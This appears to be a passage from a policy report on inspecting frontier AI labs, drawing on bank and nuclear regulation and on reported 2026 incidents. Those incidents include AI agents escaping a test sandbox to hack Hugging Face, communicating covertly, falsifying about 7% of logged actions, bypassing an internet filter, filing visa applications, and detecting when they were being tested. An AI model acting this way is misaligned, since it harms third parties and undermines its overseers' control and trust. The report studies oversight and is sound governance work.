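Bank examiners are the closest American equivalent to whole-lab inspectors, because they read internal records and question staff about their decisions. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, do much of this work. Federal law lets OCC examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

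Both agencies keep teams at the largest banks all year. In June 2012 Thomas Curry, the head of the OCC, told the Senate that about 65 of his examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase. Traders in the bank's London office still lost more than $6 billion that year.

Bank examiners usually begin with a confidential written finding and a deadline for fixing the problem. If the bank doesn't comply, the agency can lower the bank's rating, negotiate an agreement or issue a cease-and-desist order. In urgent cases, a temporary order takes effect as soon as the agency serves it, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to lift it. As a last resort, the authority that chartered the bank can close it. Regulators closed five banks in 2023 and two in 2024, out of about 4,600.

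Bank supervisors can also limit a bank's growth. After a scandal over fake accounts at Wells Fargo, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank in February 2018 to keep its total assets at or below their level at the end of 2017. The limit stayed in place until June 2025, and the bank served its customers throughout. This may be the best American precedent for slowing a company without closing it. But a bank's assets are much easier to measure than an AI model's abilities, so the nearest equivalent for a lab would probably be a cap on its compute.

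### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, published a review seven weeks later. He concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that when they found weaknesses, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

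In late 2021 examiners issued six findings about how the bank would meet withdrawals. They had noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest-rate risk as early as 2020, but made no formal finding about them until November 2022. They began preparing an enforcement agreement in 2022 but had not delivered it when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

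The Federal Reserve already had the legal power to act. Barr attributed part of the delay to a culture in which staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion. The Federal Reserve System's supervisory staff also shrank by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

At Davis-Besse, nuclear inspectors saw corrosion but missed what it meant. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners understood and recorded many of the weaknesses, but nobody forced the bank to fix them in time. Better access would not have solved either problem. An AI inspectorate could avoid some delay in enforcement by setting the consequence in advance, as reactor licences do. For example, a lab's permission to train might lapse automatically if it had not fixed a serious fault by a set date. But an automatic rule would sometimes stop harmless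 work, and labs would fight harder over every finding.

### What the RAND study recommends

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven American regimes that make organisations protect dangerous sites or sensitive data. These cover nuclear plants, chemical facilities, the power grid, health records, payment cards and government contractors. The RAND team wanted to protect AI models from theft and sabotage, but a regulator trying to pause development would face many of the same enforcement problems.

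The team found that organisations often fail to meet requirements without independent checks. The Pentagon let contractors vouch for their own computer security until a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Regulators can also lack staff or enforcement powers. At one point the health-privacy regulator had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations. The industry body for the electricity grid couldn't penalise anyone until Congress gave it that authority in 2005, and the programme for chemical sites became unenforceable when its legal authority expired in 2023.

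The team found that even regulators with strong powers use them sparingly, and usually give companies a chance to fix the fault first. That may be a sensible way to improve security, but the team couldn't determine whether it is, because there is too little public data to show which regime protects its industry best and they interviewed few current employees of AI labs.

Mitch and Malone's team doesn't pick a single model for frontier labs. It offers four options:

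- mandatory federal security standards
- security approval for AI systems that the government uses
- certification by an industry body
- voluntary cooperation between labs and government

The team thinks the choice should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers believe AI is. If policymakers think it could cause catastrophes, government-led regimes and strict standards may be justified.

The mandatory option, called SAFE-AI, would need an act of Congress and would turn the Commerce Department's AI testing centre into a regulator. It would most closely supervise developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. These developers would face site visits, staff interviews and simulated attacks by government hackers, and would have 72 hours to report a serious security incident.

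A lab that failed an audit would first receive a repair plan, with perhaps 30 days to fix critical faults and 90 days for moderate ones. If the lab missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it, in the worst cases $10 million plus $5 million for each further day. For a company with revenue of $40 billion a year, $5 million is about an hour's revenue. The regulator's power to halt frontier training or release would matter much more. It could do this for repeated or severe violations, until the lab fixed the problem.

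This sequence is too slow to enforce a pause. Frontier releases now come so quickly that a lab could finish and release a new model during a 90-day repair plan. Repair plans suit security because a lab usually wants to keep thieves out as much as the regulator does, but a lab ordered to pause may want to keep going. The regulator would need to stop the work first and hear objections afterwards, as bank regulators can with a temporary order.

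### How many inspectors frontier AI would need

Staffing in the three industries is a rough guide to how many inspectors frontier AI would need. Suppose each frontier developer has one research headquarters and four large data centres, and each inspector works 1,600 hours a year after leave and training. The table applies each industry's level of coverage to five developers (25 sites in total) and to six (30 sites).

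| Level of coverage | Five developers | Six developers |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear hours: 2,012 per site each year, before the 2026 cuts | 31 | 38 |
| Nuclear residents: two per site | 50 | 60 |
| Meat: one inspector on duty at every site, day and night | 137 | 164 |
| Large bank: 65 examiners per company | 325 | 390 |

The nuclear hours leave out preparation and report-writing, so 38 is too low even by the nuclear standard. The bank figure may be too high, since JPMorgan had about 260,000 employees in 2012, far more than any AI lab. But reading an AI lab's code and messages is more like examining a trading desk than watching a turbine, so the right number is probably closer to the bank's than the power plant's.

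A mixed design would put two residents at each data centre and 25 inspectors at each headquarters. Five or six of the 25 would staff one desk around the clock to monitor new jobs sent to the chips, about ten would read code and experiment logs, and the rest would interview employees and check security. Six developers would need 198 inspectors. With one manager, lawyer or analyst for every two inspectors, the total comes to about 300.

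That estimate depends heavily on the number of sites. If each developer used 20 data centres instead of four, the number of resident inspectors there would rise from 48 to 240. The estimate also covers only the sites that developers declare.

Headcount is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A staff of 300 would be about 4% the size of the meat inspectors' field force. Even at $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $150 million a year, about an eighth of what Congress gives FSIS.

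Expertise is much scarcer. The average salary for FSIS staff on the government's general pay scale was $79,278 in 2025, and AI labs pay experienced researchers many times that. But most inspectors wouldn't have to be researchers. Technicians can count chips and check cables, and auditors can trace who approved a job. Only the inspectors who read code would need a researcher's skills. This design includes about 60 of them, just over 1% of the treaty drafters' figure for technical staff at the top AI companies.

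A government can train some of its own experts, as the NRC does. It recruits from the Navy's nuclear programme, from industry and straight from universities, and candidates must pass an examination by a qualification board. But reactors change slowly, whereas an AI researcher who left a lab three years ago might not recognise its current methods. Postings of a year or two would keep inspectors' knowledge current, though many would then return to the companies they had inspected or take those companies' secrets to a rival. Federal law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before joining a bank they supervised. A similar rule would protect AI labs better than it protects banks, because a year-old secret is worth much less in AI, but it would also make inspectors harder to recruit.

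## The pauses of 2026 and the outsiders who examined them

In 2026, AI companies paused some of their own work without an inspector ordering them to. OpenAI halted several kinds of training and testing after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity test in July and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also halted some training and testing after finding that its models had entered real computer systems without permission during security tests. These pauses give some idea of how hard it is to stop frontier development and how long a pause lasts when no outsider can enforce it.

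### What stopped and what continued

In August, OpenAI described its first measures in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then cleared these jobs one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did not restart its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra, the company's next flagship model, had no part in the attack, but OpenAI had evidence that the model was unusually good at hacking.

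Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests and some of its reinforcement learning environments, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An environment is the set of tasks, tools and grading rules that a model trains on.

In September, the Associated Press reported a wider pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters later reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In the internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

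| Date (2026) | What stopped | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July attack | OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Other work; OpenAI mentions no halt to pre-training | OpenAI tightened its security and monitoring |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and evaluations | OpenAI put its new safety requirements in place |
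| Over by 31 August | Anthropic: outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own | Other evaluations | Anthropic set new rules for testers |
| Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models | Lower-risk environments | Anthropic added monitoring; some environments stayed paused |
| From about 25 September | OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool-using inference on its most capable models | Work on less capable models | OpenAI said it would resume once confident in added safeguards |
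| Late September | OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly its development, which a release decision does not stop | Unclear |

Each company made these decisions itself. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Neither company's account of August names an outsider who confirmed that the work had stopped, and the September reports rely on OpenAI's announcements or on what journalists learned about its internal decisions.

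The reason for OpenAI's September pause is uncertain. Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced it to a training run on 20 September in which an agent got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. An inspector with access to OpenAI's records could probably have settled the question quickly.

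In early December it was still unclear whether OpenAI had lifted that pause or set a new date for GPT-6.1 Astra. No general halt to frontier development was in force. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) described the American approach as letting companies race ahead and trusting them to brake if things get dangerous. By then Amodei had published a second essay on pacing. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei proposed five elements in it that any effective AI law should contain.

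### How the companies drew the line

The August halts were narrow, and both companies kept training models. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on Anthropic's account, judged that the company's pause in reinforcement learning was probably smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI's September pause sounds much broader, but the wording leaves unclear whether it covered all training on the most capable models or only training with tools.

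The companies mostly chose limits that an inspector could also check, such as the size of a run, the model involved and whether it could use the internet. They didn't try to separate capabilities research from safety research, although OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to its secured systems first when it restarted work.

OpenAI also adopted a rule for stopping work, which a regulator could copy. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anyone who wants to continue must therefore show that it is safe, a clearer rule than nuclear regulators had at Davis-Besse. But OpenAI's staff apply this rule to their own employer, which can change it at any time.

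OpenAI estimates that the monitoring increases the computing needed for the inference it covers by about 20%. It also says the new security requirements caused great cost and delays to frontier research, but it gives no figures for these.

Anthropic had already paused some work in April, when it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it found faults in more than 10% of those in use, including broken tasks and tasks on which a model could score well by cheating. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most teams had done so by early summer.

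Automated monitors correctly flagged some faulty environments, but Anthropic's human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms. Inspectors who used AI agents to search a lab's logs would face the same problem, probably with less knowledge of the environments than those reviewers had.

### Six days at OpenAI

The July attack led to an outside investigation that was much more like an audit than the usual tests of finished models are. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises and reported on them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI models. Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. They agreed the scope with OpenAI on 29 July, published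 their findings on 26 August and took no payment.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. They had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, what the agents did and whether the agents tried to hide it. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The terms excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its planned fixes would work. They also excluded earlier events in training, where agents had been communicating without permission since May.

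Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work, including the models' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board the agents had used. The investigators also spoke to nine researchers in some depth. But the investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too.

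They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and colleagues also found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained actions that agents had falsified. The cases they saw were small experiments, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden cases. AI inspectors would rely heavily on records like these, so they would need copies that the monitored agents cannot alter.

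OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their report after each return visit. If they had published after the first two days, the public would have had a less accurate account, even though OpenAI was cooperating.

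To check whether their dataset was missing anything, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Inspectors could use the same method in other investigations. However, OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so this check would not reveal anything missing from both. The team noticed no sign that OpenAI had removed material from the transcripts.

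The team couldn't read so much text in six days, so it used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. The same model accounted for around 5% of the agents in the attack. It produced more than 1,000 pages for the investigators, made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and tended to adopt the attacking agents' view of events. Wijk and colleagues admit they can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. The investigation therefore shows a real risk in relying on a search tool trained by the company under inspection.

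This use of AI was also expensive. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 of free AI credits, or roughly $22,000 per person per day if all three worked all six days. If the 60 code-reading inspectors in the staffing estimate above spent at that rate for 200 days a year, their AI bill would be about $270 million, well above the $150 million estimated for the whole inspectorate. Routine inspection should need much less computation than an emergency investigation, but a government should probably budget for AI as well as salaries.

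OpenAI also controlled much of what the investigators could publish. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. A reader commenting on an online copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted a neutral investigator with the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and thought the law should require this after serious incidents if companies wouldn't agree to it.

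METR wants investigations to go further, with outsiders determining whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the company's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so a lab could easily release another model before it ended.

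OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run two days after the investigators published their report. The investigators had not examined the safeguards that OpenAI cited as its reason for restarting, so the company relied on its own judgement.

The investigation was a fairly successful trial of outside audit. Three capable people reconstructed a very complicated event in a few weeks and found flaws in their own evidence. But OpenAI already knew about the attack and wanted help understanding it. The investigation did not test the different task of finding a forbidden training run that a company is trying to hide.

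### Evaluators with an employee's access

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. His main commitment was to give outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Such "embedded evaluators" work inside an AI company with continuing access, rather than testing a model shortly before its release.

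Amodei's plan has three steps, which The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes at length:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

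Anthropic can take only the first step alone. Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. He also says that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies spend the time on safety.

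The evaluators are supposed to make promises of this kind credible. They would report incidents, check whether a company follows its stated practices for training and releasing models, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic's experience is a good argument for them. It began the investigation that uncovered its three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed the July attack. Before that, it had generally reviewed only a sample of the records once a high-risk evaluation ended. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour.

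Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. It is unclear which evaluators OpenAI has chosen or what they can see.

Anthropic moved quickly, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. The evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and talk directly to Anthropic employees. This is close to the access that Choussat and Khoja want for government inspectors, although Anthropic has not said whether it includes every message and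 log.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Together they would spend about $400 million a year, more than twice the estimated cost of a 300-person inspectorate for six developers. Some of the money will presumably support work elsewhere, because ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Accenture would also work with other AI developers and that Anthropic would name more evaluators.

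Having money doesn't make an evaluator independent. Accenture earns fees by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has reason to stay on good terms with the companies that make it. *Evaluadores de IA embebidos*, a report by Argentina's Cadena 3, said several critics mocked the idea that a consultancy was qualified to evaluate AI. It also quoted Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said the qualifications for evaluators need much more standardisation. METR has more relevant experience and took no payment from OpenAI, but a few small non-profits could hardly provide evaluators for every lab.

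Anthropic says evaluators can report incidents and give the public a better-informed account of AI's risks and benefits. It is much less clear whether they could publish a finding if the company objected. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no agreed way to fund their work. An evaluator who needed the company's approval to publish would be in much the same position as the July investigators.

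Amodei's description of the embedded evaluator's role includes no power to stop a training run or a release. Evaluators could warn Anthropic's managers, who would decide what to do. The evaluators would also lack the Federal Trade Commission's legal power to demand documents. A bank examiner has similar access, but the bank can't end the examination when it becomes inconvenient. Voluntary access, including that of the outside auditors in the White House accord of September, doesn't give the public that protection. The panel on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussed who should get access to the labs' internal messages and argued that none of these arrangements would survive without legislation.

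### What the pauses prove

The halts support the claim that stopping is technically easy. OpenAI suspended a whole category of research inference and held back a major training run without needing new chips or tamper-proof monitors. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and customers could keep using the existing ones. If a government ordered a lab to stop a known run, the lab could almost certainly comply within hours.

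A government would still need to know that the lab had complied. A company that stops voluntarily has no reason to hide the same work elsewhere, but one ordered to stop may have a strong reason to. The pauses therefore provide no evidence about undeclared sites or disguised experiments. They are also short. Even if the September pause lasted into December, that is only a few months, while supporters of a mutual halt imagine one lasting years.

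The record on companies' willingness to stop is much more discouraging. Anthropic once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but dropped that commitment in February, Axios reported. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Rodriguez.

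OpenAI released Astra even though outside safety testers, who had no authority to stop the release, had told the company they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. Astra had done well in a simulation based on the July attack, where it never tried to reach forbidden targets, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of tests. But Rodriguez reports that the testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. OpenAI may have been right to release the model, but a regulator with the authority to stop it could have required better evidence first.

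Companies may also find it easier to pause after an incident like the July attack than before one. Hacking another business creates legal and commercial problems as well as safety concerns, so OpenAI had several reasons to act. A dangerous advance in automated research might harm nobody at first and give the company a large commercial advantage. The pauses are weak evidence that a lab would stop in that situation.

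Many people in the industry would rather hold back finished products than slow research. Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a company that isn't confident in a product's safety shouldn't release it. Delaying a release can prevent misuse by customers, and it might also help the United States keep its lead, because Chinese labs learn from American models after release. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count such delays as pacing, since capabilities inside the labs keep growing at the same rate.

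A rule requiring inspection only before release would also have done little to prevent the July attack. About 95% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it never intended to release. An inspectorate that waited for companies to submit finished models would not have examined that model.

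## The US federal review of frontier models

The federal government's own review of frontier models likewise gives no official the power to stop a training run. Officials put the review together during 2026 from testing agreements, an executive order, an accord with six companies and a White House task force, and nearly all of it concerns the weeks around a model's release. The government can take a finished model off the market, however, and in June it used export controls to do so within hours.

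### What the testing agreements cover

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (since renamed CAISSI), can examine models from five developers before their public release. It signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre, said in its announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models.

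Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. A model that would normally refuse to help with a cyberattack will then attempt one, so testers get a better idea of its ability. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings and after release.

The centre evaluates models rather than inspecting labs, and it can test only what a developer gives it. NIST expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements" and mentions no right to enter a lab, read its training records or delay a release.

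### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests of how well a model can attack computer systems. They also had to design a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government. A release under the order would go like this:

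1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects secret government networks, makes that decision after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.
3. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days.
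4. The developer releases the model to "trusted partners" that it has chosen together with the government, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely. The order sets no condition for this.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the model goes to the first trusted partners. This is before public release, which news reports often treat as the end point. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the same sequence as the order.

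The benchmark measures only cyber ability, so the review would not cover a model that could do most of a lab's research but was mediocre at hacking. Yet automated research is what Favaro and Clark, and Choussat and Khoja, most want to be able to stop. The two abilities probably overlap a good deal because both depend on writing and understanding code, but an official who wanted early warning of recursive self-improvement would choose different tests.

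Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, therefore describes the review as voluntary. The clause stops officials from using that section as their legal authority for a licence, but it doesn't affect their powers under other laws, which a later section of the order expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

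### Two models taken offline

On 12 June, Anthropic received a directive barring all foreign nationals from two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was its new public model, and Mythos 5 was a restricted version with fewer safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

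The order came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that controls exports of sensitive technology. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the order followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made the model do cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government never published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge who was right.

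Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote in the letter lifting the controls that the company had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. It would offer Mythos 5 only to approved American organisations. The two sides negotiated these terms in private.

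The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive the first known American use of export controls of this kind. It is the best evidence that the federal government already has some authority to halt frontier AI activity, since officials needed no new law or court order and Anthropic complied the same evening. But the directive only cut off access to finished models and did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones.

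The Commerce Department might also be able to issue a similar directive for a model still in training. The lab's foreign researchers would then have to stop working on it. American staff could continue, but the project could slow badly at companies that employ many foreign researchers. Nobody has tried this, and a court might not allow it. The Atlantic Council already considers export controls a poor fit for the Fable case, because they normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon.

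Two weeks later, a government request was enough to limit OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June the company released the model to a small group of partners instead of the general public, and Altman said openly that the government had asked it to. According to Axios, the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI released the model broadly the next day.

### An unpublished rulebook

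The White House presented its voluntary framework to the companies on 4 August but declined to publish it. McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called the decision "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Some of the framework's contents leaked, and Nolan (2026) collected the available accounts in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Open-weight models appear to be exempt, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most.

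The framework also seems to move the review later. The June order lets a developer submit a model that is still under development, but according to Nolan, officials told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible rather than early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). A practical reason is that testing an early checkpoint may reveal little about the finished model. But training is almost complete by the time a model is nearly ready to launch, so a review at that stage could stop very little of it.

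Under one reported term, the company's employees would have limited access to a model while officials examine it. If that is accurate, a lab could not freely use its newest model to speed up its own research for up to 30 days. This is the closest the review comes to a pause on internal use, though researchers could go back to the previous model, and the company would have agreed to the restriction voluntarily.

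### The accord of 29 September

Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement, was not among the signatories. The companies promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), and keep it from hacking into other systems
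- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

Under the accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies will monitor their models themselves "during training and deployment". The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and the accord doesn't entitle any official to see them.

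The accord also leaves the auditing largely undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that there is no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. A company could satisfy the text with a thorough audit or a superficial one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories conceded that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, but for now the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

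### The Super Intelligence Force and its directive

Five days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of federal officials, to coordinate federal AI strategy and recommend how to oversee the technology. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. His deputy is Scott Kupor, who runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. The group has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations.

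In its first action, taken within ten days, the force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and to fix it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Anthropic had prompted the directive by reporting that one of its test models had filled in visa applications on the State Department's public website, 19 in August and one in May. The department had processed none of them, and its systems were unharmed.

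The force described reporting as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. But it did not explain how it would check compliance or what would happen to a company that did not report, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relayed earlier coverage by Axios. On 17 October, Clayton said Americans want to know that "the government is the cop on the beat", but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the force was still considering mandatory reporting, which would make the directive closer to a strongly worded request than to a rule.

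Penalties might come from the Justice Department. On 5 November it announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, with members from the FBI and the department's National Security Division. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the founding memo, much of which emphasises misuse of AI by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters. Prosecutors could also look at labs whose agents break into computers, because the June order told the attorney general to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, which would be hard to prove if an agent acted against its developer's wishes. The law also punishes the break-in itself, while the October directive concerns failure to report one.

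Even without penalties, the directive could give officials their earliest view of a model. The visa applications came from a test model, and OpenAI's September incident happened during a training run. A company that promptly reported such incidents would be telling the government about models that might be months from release. But officials would learn only that something had gone wrong, and they would not hear about training runs that went smoothly.

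### One model from first run to release

In this hypothetical example, a lab releases a new model to the public 220 days after training begins. The dates below are invented, and the lab cooperates throughout.

| Day | What the lab does | What an official learns | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts pre-training | Nothing | None in the review |
| 90 | Starts post-training | Nothing | None in the review |
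| 110 | Lets its staff use the model for research | Nothing | None in the review; an export order against foreign staff is untested |
| 120 | Discovers that a test agent has broken into another company's computers | The incident, if the lab follows the October directive | None over training; prosecutors can investigate the break-in |
| 150 | Asks whether the model is covered | That the model exists, and how well it can hack | None; the NSA director can designate the model but not block it |
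| 160 | Hands over a nearly finished version | What testers find in up to 30 days | None in the order; officials can ask for a delay |
| 190 | Releases it to trusted partners | Which partners have it | Export controls |
| 220 | Releases it to the public | How it behaves in wide use | Export controls, as in June |

If nothing goes wrong in testing, officials first learn of the model on day 150, more than two thirds of the way to release, when most of its training is over. By the time the reported limits on staff access apply, the lab's researchers have used the model freely for 50 days. A lab that declined to take part could keep the government from learning of the model until day 190 or later.

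President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, including runs they were still planning. Under that rule, officials would have learned about this model much sooner, on day 0, if it was large enough. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's order also gave officials no power to forbid a run, but inspectors need such reports to know which runs to check.

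The table would look worse for a research model that the lab never meant to release, like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Such a model would never reach the steps that start on day 150.

### Licence or voluntary scheme?

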